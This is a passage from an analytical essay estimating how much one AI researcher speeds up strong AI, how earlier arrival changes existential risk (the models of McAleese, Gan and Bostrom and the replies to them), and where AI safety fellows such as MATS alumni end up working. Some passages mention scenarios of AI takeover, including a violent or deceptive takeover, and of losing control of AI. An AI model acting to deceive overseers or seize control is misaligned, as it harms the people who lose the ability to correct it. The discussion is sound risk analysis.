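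The research model can be used to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra reasons that for overall AI progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Because labour is only half of what produces those methods, researchers have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Months of faster progress have also made easy ideas scarcer, so Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times. Ord's figure of a 1.4-fold speedup would require methods to arrive only 1.8 times as fast and researchers to be about 3.2 times as productive.

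Anthropic's employees gave even higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR considered it very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier figure of 4, asking how exactly the question was worded and how long people had spent answering it. People may also work faster without producing much more of value, because they use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people said AI tools made their work about 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

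Tadepalli accepts the speed-up but thinks less of it is due to AI. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR's confidence about compute concerned training runs. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the speed-up to under half. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI down should limit computing power for research.

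AI's effect on how much a new human researcher speeds up progress depends on whether it helps researchers or works without them. If it makes all researchers more productive in the same proportion, a new researcher's share of the work is still one in *N*. Suppose that methods now arrive three times as fast while computing power grows as before, so that overall progress is twice as fast. The share of progress due to methods, *s*, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the time left until strong AI falls from 5 years to 2.5. One more researcher among 5,000 then brings strong AI forward by about 1.3 hours, compared with 1.75 hours before.

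When AI does research on its own, the newcomer's share of the total work shrinks. METR was told that most of the gain so far came from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's own figures show that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, with people supervising. If AI working alone supplied a quarter of all research labour, the 1.3 hours would fall to about one. If it did four times as much as all human researchers combined, they would fall to about 16 minutes.

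Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much. With *λ* = 0.4, a company would need about 16 times as many researchers for methods to arrive three times as fast, assuming it could find them and they could all work together. A company that can buy this much labour as software has less use for another competent programmer. It may have more use for someone who knows which experiments are worth running, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. So AI may widen the gap between the top researcher and the median one.

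People who still have to train may have little time to affect the pace of AI. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. If that happens, nearly all of a new doctoral student's effect on the pace of AI will come from what they do before they finish their first year.

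## How much an earlier arrival of strong AI changes the risk

A researcher who brings strong AI forward by an hour or two adds to existential risk only if earlier arrival makes a catastrophe more likely. If strong AI arrives a year early, safety researchers have one year less to work and governments have one year less to pass laws. But a safe strong AI could also help a year sooner against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters.

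Let *P* be the chance that strong AI causes an existential catastrophe, *p* the amount by which one more year of preparation would lower *P*, and *s* the chance that some other existential catastrophe happens in a given year. If a safe strong AI would put an end to the other dangers, the risk added by each year of earlier arrival is roughly

*r* = *p* − *s* × (1 − *P*)

The last factor is needed because another disaster destroys humanity's future only if strong AI wouldn't have destroyed it anyway. If *p* is 1 percentage point, *s* is 0.1 points and *P* is 50%, then *r* is 0.95 points. At that rate, a frontier researcher who brings strong AI forward by 1.75 hours raises the chance of catastrophe by about two in a million.

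### Other disasters during the wait

McAleese, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put a number on each of these terms in 2022. Most of them come from *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord estimated the existential risks of this century. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because people had done so little alignment work, and that each further year of research would take off 1 percentage point. (Ord's figure for AI over the century was only 10%, but Ord allowed for the effort that people would make to reduce it.)

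Among the other dangers, state risks, which build up year by year, are small. Ord put the risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics, the total is 0.003 percentage points a year. A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years before these dangers added up to much.

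The step risks are much larger. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen technologies another 1 in 30, and other man-made dangers 1 in 50. Together these total about 8%, close to the 10% he gave AI. McAleese thinks the best argument for hurrying is that if a safe strong AI came first, humanity would have to survive only one dangerous invention instead of several.

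McAleese leaves open which effect is larger, but spreading the 8% risk from other technologies evenly over a century gives about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of what a year of alignment research is supposed to remove. The two would match only if those technologies arrived within about eight years. McAleese says that estimates within a factor of ten are good enough, since the risks differ so much in size. That is true of the comparison with asteroids and nuclear war but not of this one, because if a year of alignment research removes only 0.1 points, the two effects are nearly equal.

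Ord's figures may also be too low for the years just before strong AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely before anyone has strong AI to prevent them, and that great powers may be most tempted to fight as one of them nears a decisive lead. If so, *s* is higher during the wait, which favours a shorter wait. But if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, slowing AI also delays some of that danger.

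A reviewer doubted that the risk from AI would fall in a straight line as strong AI is delayed, since getting from 50% to 49% is surely easier than getting from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that a growing number of researchers, working on systems ever more like the final one, would make up for the lack of easy discoveries, but later added a curve in which the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. If that fraction is 2% and the risk starts at 50%, the first year of delay removes 1 point, the fiftieth about 0.4, and a year after about 120 years only 0.08. The shape of the curve therefore matters for a decision about waiting a century but hardly affects one about speeding up strong AI by a day.

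### What the extra year goes into

Gan gets a much larger estimate of *p* from a scenario in which a company uses the extra time differently. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, judges that people would have a 75% chance of losing control of AI during an 18-month rush from AI that can do all of a company's software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Gan lets the company spend up to a year on safety before the rush starts. The company's computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then carry out the same rush with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and give the rest to safety. The risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as the forecasters' judgement implies.

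One year of delay removes 67 percentage points of risk in Gan's scenario and 1 point in McAleese's paper. Much of the difference comes from what the company does during the delay. In Gan's scenario, it puts all its computing power into safety at first, and customers go without two years' worth of service. On the normal path, it gives safety 5% and capabilities half. Gan's model also includes both state and step risks, so going slower without doing more safety work can raise the total risk, because the steps stay as dangerous as before and the extra months add state risk.

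A new capabilities researcher shortens the ordinary path to strong AI, on which safety gets 5%. Multiplying the researcher's 1.75 hours by 67 points a year would be wrong even under Gan's scenario, because nobody would have spent those hours the way Gan's company spends its pause. Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much protection safety research produces, so the 67 points come from the forecasters' opinions and the model's assumptions.

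Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and thinks a violent or deceptive AI takeover is less likely in the later ones. The safety field would have had more years to grow, governments more warning, and researchers more time to learn from other sciences. In the 2027 world, Forethought expects no binding international agreements on the most powerful AI and no major US government spending on safety. The main counterargument is that today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values. A later kind of AI that learned by winning strategy games might be much harder to align.

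This comparison probably overstates the harm a new researcher does. Forethought expects slower progress at the critical time in worlds where strong AI arrives later, partly because it tends to arrive late where AI is hard to improve. An extra researcher doesn't change how hard AI is to improve. Bringing strong AI forward from June to May would lose a month of safety research and lawmaking, but it wouldn't make gradual progress sudden.

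### Bostrom's model of people alive today

People also go on dying of ordinary causes while they wait for strong AI, about 170,000 of them every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks which launch date would give people alive today the longest lives. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means about 1,400 years. Launching now is then better than never launching if

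(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *P* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people can also wait while safety improves. Bostrom's main equation gives the number of years that a person can expect to live if the launch comes after *t* years:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

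Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The first term counts the years a person lives during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Safety work cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year, so

*P*(*t*) = *P*(0) × (1 − *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>

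Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. The best wait is about eight months, when the risk is still 18.6%, and it raises life expectancy by only about ten months. The table gives the best wait for other values.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
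| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short at the bottom because the danger soon passes, and mostly zero at the top because waiting achieves little. Other assumptions change the best wait by a few years. In the example with a 20% risk, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years for people who value each later year 3% less than the one before. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to zero.

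The death rate matters more than any of these. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives people an average of 40 more years, but real people die mostly in old age, so far fewer than 2.5% of them die in the next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of 8 billion people. At that rate, the best wait in the same example is about 11 years instead of eight months. If the rate is 1%, to allow for today's population aging during the wait, the best wait is closer to nine years.

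Against Barnett, the threshold for a year's delay was the share of people who die in that year. The equation lowers it, so that another year is worthwhile for people alive today if it cuts the risk by more than roughly

*m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *P*)

because strong AI would have saved the people who die during the wait only if it didn't cause a catastrophe. On McAleese's figures, *P* is 50% and a year's delay removes 1 point. The real death rate puts the threshold at about 0.4 points, so waiting is better. Bostrom's 2.5% puts it at 1.25 points, so launching is better. Two people who agree completely about AI, and who both ignore future generations, would give opposite advice because of the way they model ordinary deaths.

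Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Until superintelligence can be built, researchers have to work on weaker systems. After that, they can study superintelligence itself and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of the scenarios, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach the capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

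This is at most partial support for recruiting capabilities researchers, because they help only with the first half of the plan, reaching strong AI sooner, and someone still has to pause. Bostrom admits that it is unclear which company leads, that the lead is only a few months, and that a pause by the leader ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom also thinks the arrival date is hard to change, and that a small change to the pause would matter more than an equally small change to the arrival date. On that view, a recruit who makes a pause slightly more likely does more good than one who makes strong AI arrive an hour sooner.

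### What changes when future people count

Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 130 million births a year as now. Extinction would then cost 1.3 trillion future lives as well as the 8 billion present ones. If a year's delay costs the 62 million lives that strong AI would have saved, it is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

62 million / 1.308 trillion

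or about 0.005 percentage points. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same sum gives about 0.78 points. McAleese's 1 point is slightly above that threshold and about 200 times the lower one.

If humanity has a future of millions of years, ordinary deaths would hardly affect the answer. The remaining drawback of waiting is the risk of other existential disasters, about 0.003 percentage points a year from nuclear war, natural disasters and similar causes, and perhaps 0.08 from new technologies. So a person who cares mainly about the present has to compare the safety gained by waiting with the death rate, while a longtermist has to compare it with other existential risks. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be best from a longtermist view, and the new paper leaves that analysis for later work.

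A longtermist might still favour speed in general, because every later improvement in human life would come sooner too. Toby Ord has argued that this benefit depends on whether the end of humanity also comes sooner. If all progress came a year sooner but humanity ended on the same date, people would skip one year like the present and gain an extra year at the highest level they ever reach. If the end also came a year sooner, they would skip that year and gain nothing in return.

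Suppose life is worth 1 unit a year now and 100 units a year for most of the next 10,000 years, about a million units in total. Advancing everything by a year adds 99 units if the end date is fixed. That is about 0.01% of the total, so an extra 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk would cancel the gain. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity loses 1 unit instead. Faster progress wouldn't change when the sun dies, but it would bring humanity's own dangerous inventions sooner. Ord thinks nobody knows enough about which kind of end is likelier, and that changing which kinds of progress come first matters more than advancing everything.

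A capabilities researcher makes strong AI arrive a little sooner, while theoretical alignment research, legislation and international trust stay roughly where they were. This changes the order of developments in the direction that worries most longtermists. Ord's case of a harmless loss of 1 unit therefore understates the harm of this kind of acceleration, unless AI advances those other things as fast as it advances itself.

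### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom wrote that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He told critics that it might be part of the right overall view, but was not the whole of it. Many of them still objected that it left out future people. Oliver Habryka compared the approach to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

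Another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, the best wait went from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. The wait grew by at least four years in every case Bostrom considered. This happens because *E*(*t*) is nearly flat around its peak. Waiting five years lowers a person's life expectancy of 1,121 years by only about 2%, so even weak concern for descendants justifies the wait.

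Bostrom and Habryka also disagreed about what people actually value. Habryka pointed to climate policy and to rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such things than on comforts for the present population, and often leave debts to the next one. A third participant cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Better surveys could settle some of this, but not Habryka's main point that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any.

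Jan Kulveit objected that the paper values the lives of people alive today in years of healthy life, which doesn't capture their wishes for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom accepted that such wishes exist and said that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks most people would refuse to accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, and that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This disagreement is about who has the right to take the risk, so a better estimate of *P* wouldn't end it, although it might change the result of a vote.

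A related objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows *P* to stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One reader noticed that the simplest model therefore rates a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it may leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates life expectancy, that later versions take more into account, and that killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not.

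Other readers questioned factual assumptions. One doubted that everybody would get the longer life. If only one person in ten did, and the others kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 77%. With one in a hundred, it would fall to 25%. Another reader feared that companies might align superintelligence only to its owners, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The equation doesn't include outcomes worse than death, and adding a likely one could reverse its result.

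Medicine might also extend lives without strong AI. One critic complained that Bostrom works out what would follow from this but never says how likely it is. The likelihood matters a lot. In Bostrom's own example, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. Bostrom replied to critics that progress on longevity has been slow, that hardly anyone signs up to have their body frozen, and that AI short of superintelligence might help. Researchers could make progress on this disagreement because it concerns the next few decades of biology.

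Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, including cheating, military secrecy and a stock of unused hardware. A reader argued that most of these describe a failed pause, since a successful one would also stop progress on hardware and methods. Whether governments could run a successful pause is an empirical question, but it has little bearing on an individual's choice of career, because a student's decision to stay out of machine learning doesn't create a secret programme or require inspections.

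### Whether effort counts for more if strong AI comes soon

The good that a safety recruit does, *b*, may also depend on when strong AI arrives. People often say that work on AI risk matters most if strong AI is close, because the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. Forethought thinks this argument leaves out the value of the future that people would have if a takeover were prevented. The benefit of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by that value, which may vary with the arrival date.

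Two of Forethought's researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated it by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other failures: a handful of people seizing power, a different global catastrophe, leaders with bad values, and a society that reasons or bargains its way to a poor outcome. Mia's figures for 2035 were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 0.27, against 0.21 for 2027. Will's totals were much lower, at 0.068 and 0.044. Both put the 2035 future 30 to 50% above the 2027 one, mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power when progress is fast. They thought the 2045 future was worth less than the 2035 one because China would be likelier to lead. (The note puts the gap at up to 90%, but Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given there, which brings it down to about 75%.)

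If strong AI is equally likely to arrive in 2027 or 2035, a person who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition. Donors probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should plan for even later dates. The researchers call their numbers guesses and say they might have reached the opposite order on another day.

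Forethought also expects people who work on these risks to gain resources over time. Effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. If strong AI arrives earlier, less of that growth will happen first. But many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and Forethought expects them to have less influence if governments or Chinese companies take over AI development.

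Forethought considers outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI automates its own research by 2027, because they won't have finished training. The harm they could do by speeding up AI would also be much smaller, for the same reason. A student who will start work in 2031 can affect the outcome only if strong AI arrives later than that. In that case Forethought expects a lower risk of takeover and a larger safety field, so both *r* and *b* may be smaller than for somebody who can start tomorrow.

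## Where people recruited to work on AI safety end up

Recruits offset the acceleration they cause only if they do safety work for long enough. The best records of whether they do this come from MATS, which has asked its alumni several times where they work. Most of those who answered said they work on safety.

### What MATS alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed people who had completed its earlier programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for staying safe even if an AI turns out to be misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

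An erratum to the results lists three people working on AI capabilities. If all three were among the 72, the share is 4.2%. That is still small, but 72 people are too few to measure a rare outcome well. Even if they were a random sample of all alumni, three cases would be compatible with a true share from about 1% to 12%.

The alumni who replied were not a random sample. About 85 didn't reply, and someone who has joined a capabilities team has less reason than most to fill in a form from a safety programme. If a fifth of those 85 had gone into capabilities, about 13% of all alumni would be working there. In the worst case, where all 85 had, there would be 88 people in capabilities and 56 in safety. That is still far better than one safety researcher for every five in capabilities, the stricter end of Kidd's break-even range. So non-response can't overturn the case for MATS if Kidd's range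 is right, though anyone who rejects that range needs a different kind of evidence.

A commenter later reported eight MATS alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, citing "longitudinal MATS career data" but giving no sample size, dates or definitions. The ratio in the 2024 survey was higher, at 35 to 1, or about 12 to 1 after the erratum. More alumni may have moved into capabilities since then, or MATS may have become better at finding the ones who already had. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS tells applicants that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If this and the eight-to-one ratio are both right, roughly 10% work in capabilities, or about 45 of MATS's 446 fellows.

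MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its analysis by cohort covers 106 of them. Depending on the cohort, it puts 83 to 100% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 50 to 100% at a "frontier lab", a term MATS doesn't define. The figures for the latest cohort are 94% and 100%, so "frontier lab" can't have its usual meaning here. The written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, "50–80%+". MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply, and treats the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

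Timing also makes the results look better than they should. Of the 106 people, 33 were in the summer 2025 cohort, so they had barely finished the fellowship or were still in its extension when they answered. Almost everyone at that stage works on safety.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers a smaller group, 36 fellows who stayed on for four more months after their mentors endorsed them and they won their own funding. Five months after the extension ended, 18 of them completed a survey or interview. Eleven worked full time on safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no job. Many had hoped to join a frontier company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join a frontier company and did so. One fellow got a technical job at such a company, outside safety.

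These were strong candidates, but the shortage of jobs still held them back. Fellows in those years reportedly joked that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't get a safety job. The number of recruits who end up in capabilities depends partly on the number of safety jobs. Fellowships may now produce more graduates in a year than the whole field employed in 2025. The figures from 2024 could therefore be too optimistic for people finishing now, unless new funding creates jobs as fast as the programmes train people.

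### What 647 LinkedIn profiles add

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, published by early 2026, avoided the problem of who answers surveys by using 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships. Of these, 218 were from MATS and 118 were from GovAI, which trains researchers in AI policy. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay separately estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside explicit safety teams.

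That makes about 18 people in safety for each one in the other group, but it isn't a ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. The 30 could include lawyers and policy staff, and they don't include people who train models at smaller companies. When a commenter asked which roles and companies the 30 were in, Clay offered to look into it.

The 80% figure is also rough. Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and without formally defining safety work, and told a surprised reader that it involved "eyeballing it a bit". Clay was somewhat reassured that MATS reports a similar figure, but MATS fellows make up a third of the dataset, so the two figures aren't fully independent.

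Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field may remove it, although a prestigious fellowship also looks good to frontier companies, which is a reason to keep it. The dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship, and 72 of the 647 went on to another one. Clay probably counted a second fellowship as working in safety, in which case some of the 80% had not yet had to find a job.

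### Safety jobs at companies that build frontier models

All these figures count safety jobs at frontier companies as safety work. In a survey for a MATS career fair, fellows were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd explained that 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and that some of the best teams in that field were at those companies.

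Some safety staff look for new methods, while others build them into products and have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. A fellow in the second kind of job would probably tick "safety" on a survey, and that would be accurate. But the work also helps to ship the product, which is what Ellen objects to.

Clay's data limit how much this could matter. If most of the 80% work at non-profits, fewer than 40% of alumni can be in safety jobs at frontier companies. The true share must be well below that, since universities, governments and small firms employ some of the rest. But if it were 40%, and every one of those jobs did as much harm as a capabilities job, about 40 people would be doing good for every 45 doing harm. The programme would still be good on Kidd's estimate, but Ellen would be unlikely to accept that estimate.

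MATS also defines success generously. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* counts alumni who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more alignment-relevant work or gain skills that could later get them hired for it. This is reasonable for those who do return to alignment, but until then, anyone learning skills in a capabilities job is doing capabilities research, whatever they intend to do next.

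### What they would have done otherwise

A fellowship's effect depends on what its fellows would have done without it, so even a perfect count of where alumni work wouldn't measure that effect. Suppose 100 fellows finish a programme, 80 go into safety, 10 go into capabilities and the rest leave AI. The table gives four invented possibilities for what the same 100 people would have done without the programme.

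| Without the fellowship | Safety researchers added | Capabilities researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in safety, 10 in capabilities | 20 | 0 |
| 30 in safety, 50 in capabilities | 50 | −40 |
| 5 in safety, none in capabilities | 75 | 10 |
| 80 in safety, 5 in capabilities | 0 | 5 |

A survey of the fellowship's alumni would give the same results in all four cases. In the second case, the fellowship slows capabilities research. In the fourth, it only does harm, because it trains people who would have gone into safety anyway and makes a few of them skilled enough for a frontier company to hire.

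Kidd's argument that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway is roughly the second case. MATS also deliberately made itself less attractive than industry. It paid much less than an industry internship, expected applicants to know the basics of AI safety, and asked them hard questions about it, so people who only wanted a career in AI had easier ways to get one.

Kidd's argument rested on the fellows' backgrounds (only 10% were undergraduates), but a graduate student in physics or maths doesn't necessarily end up in machine learning. MATS did ask some fellows what they might otherwise have done that winter. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% of fellows said alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said work at a technology company on something other than alignment. They could give more than one answer. So some fellows fit the first case and some may fit the second, but the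 question was about one winter rather than a career, and people aren't very good at predicting what they would have done.

Kidd describes the main benefit of MATS as speeding up careers in safety rather than converting people to the field. Without MATS, he says, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with other safety researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails. This implies that many fellows would have reached safety research anyway, only later and less well trained, so MATS adds a year or two of safety work per person rather than a whole career. That is still a large gain if strong AI is five years away, because somebody who starts now instead of in two years does five years of work rather than three. But that person was never going to be a capabilities researcher, so keeping them out of capabilities work can't be counted as another benefit of the fellowship.

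When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30). Both are as useful for getting a capabilities job as for getting a safety job.

Clay calls the counterfactual question the "Golden Egg" and has asked others to help answer it. Nobody seems to have done so, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, which also criticises some programmes for giving different placement figures on different web pages.

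A lottery could partly show how a fellowship changes where people end up working. Suppose MATS drew 100 fellows at random from 200 suitable applicants, and a year and a half later 80% of the winners worked in safety against 60% of the losers. That gap is about three times its standard error, so one cohort would be enough to detect it. Suppose the fellowship also halved the share who went into capabilities, from 9% to 4.5%, which is the effect critics care about most. That gap is only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance, so MATS would need about five such cohorts to have a good chance of detecting it.

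Kidd has discussed randomising applicants and pointed out that the rest of the world, not the participants, would bear the risk, presumably because a worse cohort would do less to make AI safe. He also warns that early results, such as whether participants get jobs, could be highly misleading about existential risk, which nobody can observe directly.

MATS could learn a lot about how it affects careers without admitting people by lottery. In 2026 about 2,200 people applied, some 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked the finalists and put the lower-ranked ones on a waiting list. It would take little work to look up where the people who narrowly missed out work now, and they should be nearly as able and as worried about AI as the people who narrowly got in. If nearly as large a share of them ended up in safety, the fellowship changed fewer careers than its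 placement rate suggests.

### Evidence that recruitment changes careers

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and many similar programmes, surveyed a different group of people, who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, policy organisations and safety groups. Coefficient Giving asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers without offering a list of options, so they could have written "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

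In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. This is decent evidence that deliberate recruitment affects what people do, because most respondents wouldn't have named a student group or a career-advice website if careers depended only on money, family and personal interest.

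However, the respondents were people for whom recruitment had worked or seemed to be working. A student who attended the same group and then took a job training models for an advertising company had little chance of being asked. The survey therefore can't show how many people the programmes sent into capabilities work. Bergal's account of the survey also doesn't separate respondents who worked on safety at AI companies from any who didn't. Some respondents may have wanted to please an organisation that paid for their work.

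An important influence may also have only brought forward a decision the person would have made anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a GovAI fellowship with making him useful much sooner, but thinks he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". Since each respondent could name four influences, four programmes could also claim credit for the same career.

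Recruiting people to work on AI safety can also lead them into capabilities work. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* described helping an AI safety non-profit recruit people at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious success was someone with a job outside machine learning who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided to work on it by the end of their conversations. A few months later, this person went to work on capabilities at OpenAI and stayed there.

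The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, and one story can't show otherwise. But the story is a clear example of the table's third case, in which a programme brings someone into AI who would have stayed out. The commenter's explanation is that a recruiter may change the next ten years of someone's life in a few hours, with little idea of what that person will do in that time.

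### Whether people change after they join

Experts 1 and 4 suspect that people who join capabilities companies come to worry less about AI. If they are right, a recruit can keep a safety job, and still count as a success in surveys, while becoming less concerned about the danger.

Optimists may be more willing to join frontier AI companies in the first place, which makes it hard to tell whether working there changes people's views. Suppose 30% of people in AI safety think alignment will be easy, and they are twice as likely as the others to join a frontier company. Then 46% of those who join will think so, even if nobody has changed their mind. Staff may also become more optimistic for good reasons, because they see the latest models and safety methods before anyone else.

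In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate, from one to ten, how committed each fellow was to reducing the risk from AI. A five meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. The median rating was eight, and 85% of fellows got at least a six. Among those who got a five or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier company, compared with 27% of the rest.

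Kidd suggested that mentors at these companies might judge more strictly or have less committed fellows, and that both were probably true. A critic thought the second explanation much more likely, and doubted that people who had chosen to work at a frontier company were the right judges of commitment. If the critic is right, some of what looks like drift happens before anyone is hired. That would be partly good news, because a fellowship can choose more committed people but can do little about how an employer influences them later.

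People also move from capabilities work to safety work. One MATS graduate took a job on a frontier company's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as possible. Coxon's resignation and the July 2026 petition show that some people keep worrying while they work at these companies. The petition isn't evidence of how often employees stop worrying, though, because nobody knows how many of the non-signers were worried when they arrived.

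To measure properly whether working at an AI company changes people's views of the danger, someone would have to survey the same people before they joined and again a few years later, and compare them with similar people who went to non-profits. Fellowships are well placed to do this, since they already ask applicants about their views and motives.

Even slow drift from safety to capabilities would add up. If 100 alumni started with 80 in safety and 10 in capabilities, and 3% of the safety researchers moved to capabilities each year, then after five years about 69 would be in safety and 21 in capabilities. The ratio would have fallen from 8 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and after ten years it would be less than 2 to 1. Surveys in which most respondents are recent graduates would miss nearly all of this. Clay lists the share of alumni still in safety after one, two and three years as something the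 dataset could show, and MATS could presumably work it out from its own career data. The people who leave will at least have done some years of safety work first, and if strong AI is as close as Shlegeris fears, it will arrive before most of today's fellows have had ten years to drift.

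## What safety-minded founders and employees have changed at AI companies

A fellowship that puts eight graduates into safety for each one in capabilities could still do net harm if one of its capabilities graduates started a frontier company. An average frontier researcher brings strong AI forward by perhaps 1.75 hours. A founder who brought it forward by a month would have as much effect as about 400 average researchers, which is close to the total number of MATS alumni by January 2026 (446). Surveys of typical recruits can't measure the harm or good such rare people do, so the evidence has to come from the few whose history is on record.

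### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who feared strong AI helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* summarises a New York Times account in which those who feared it most decided that they should be the ones to build it.

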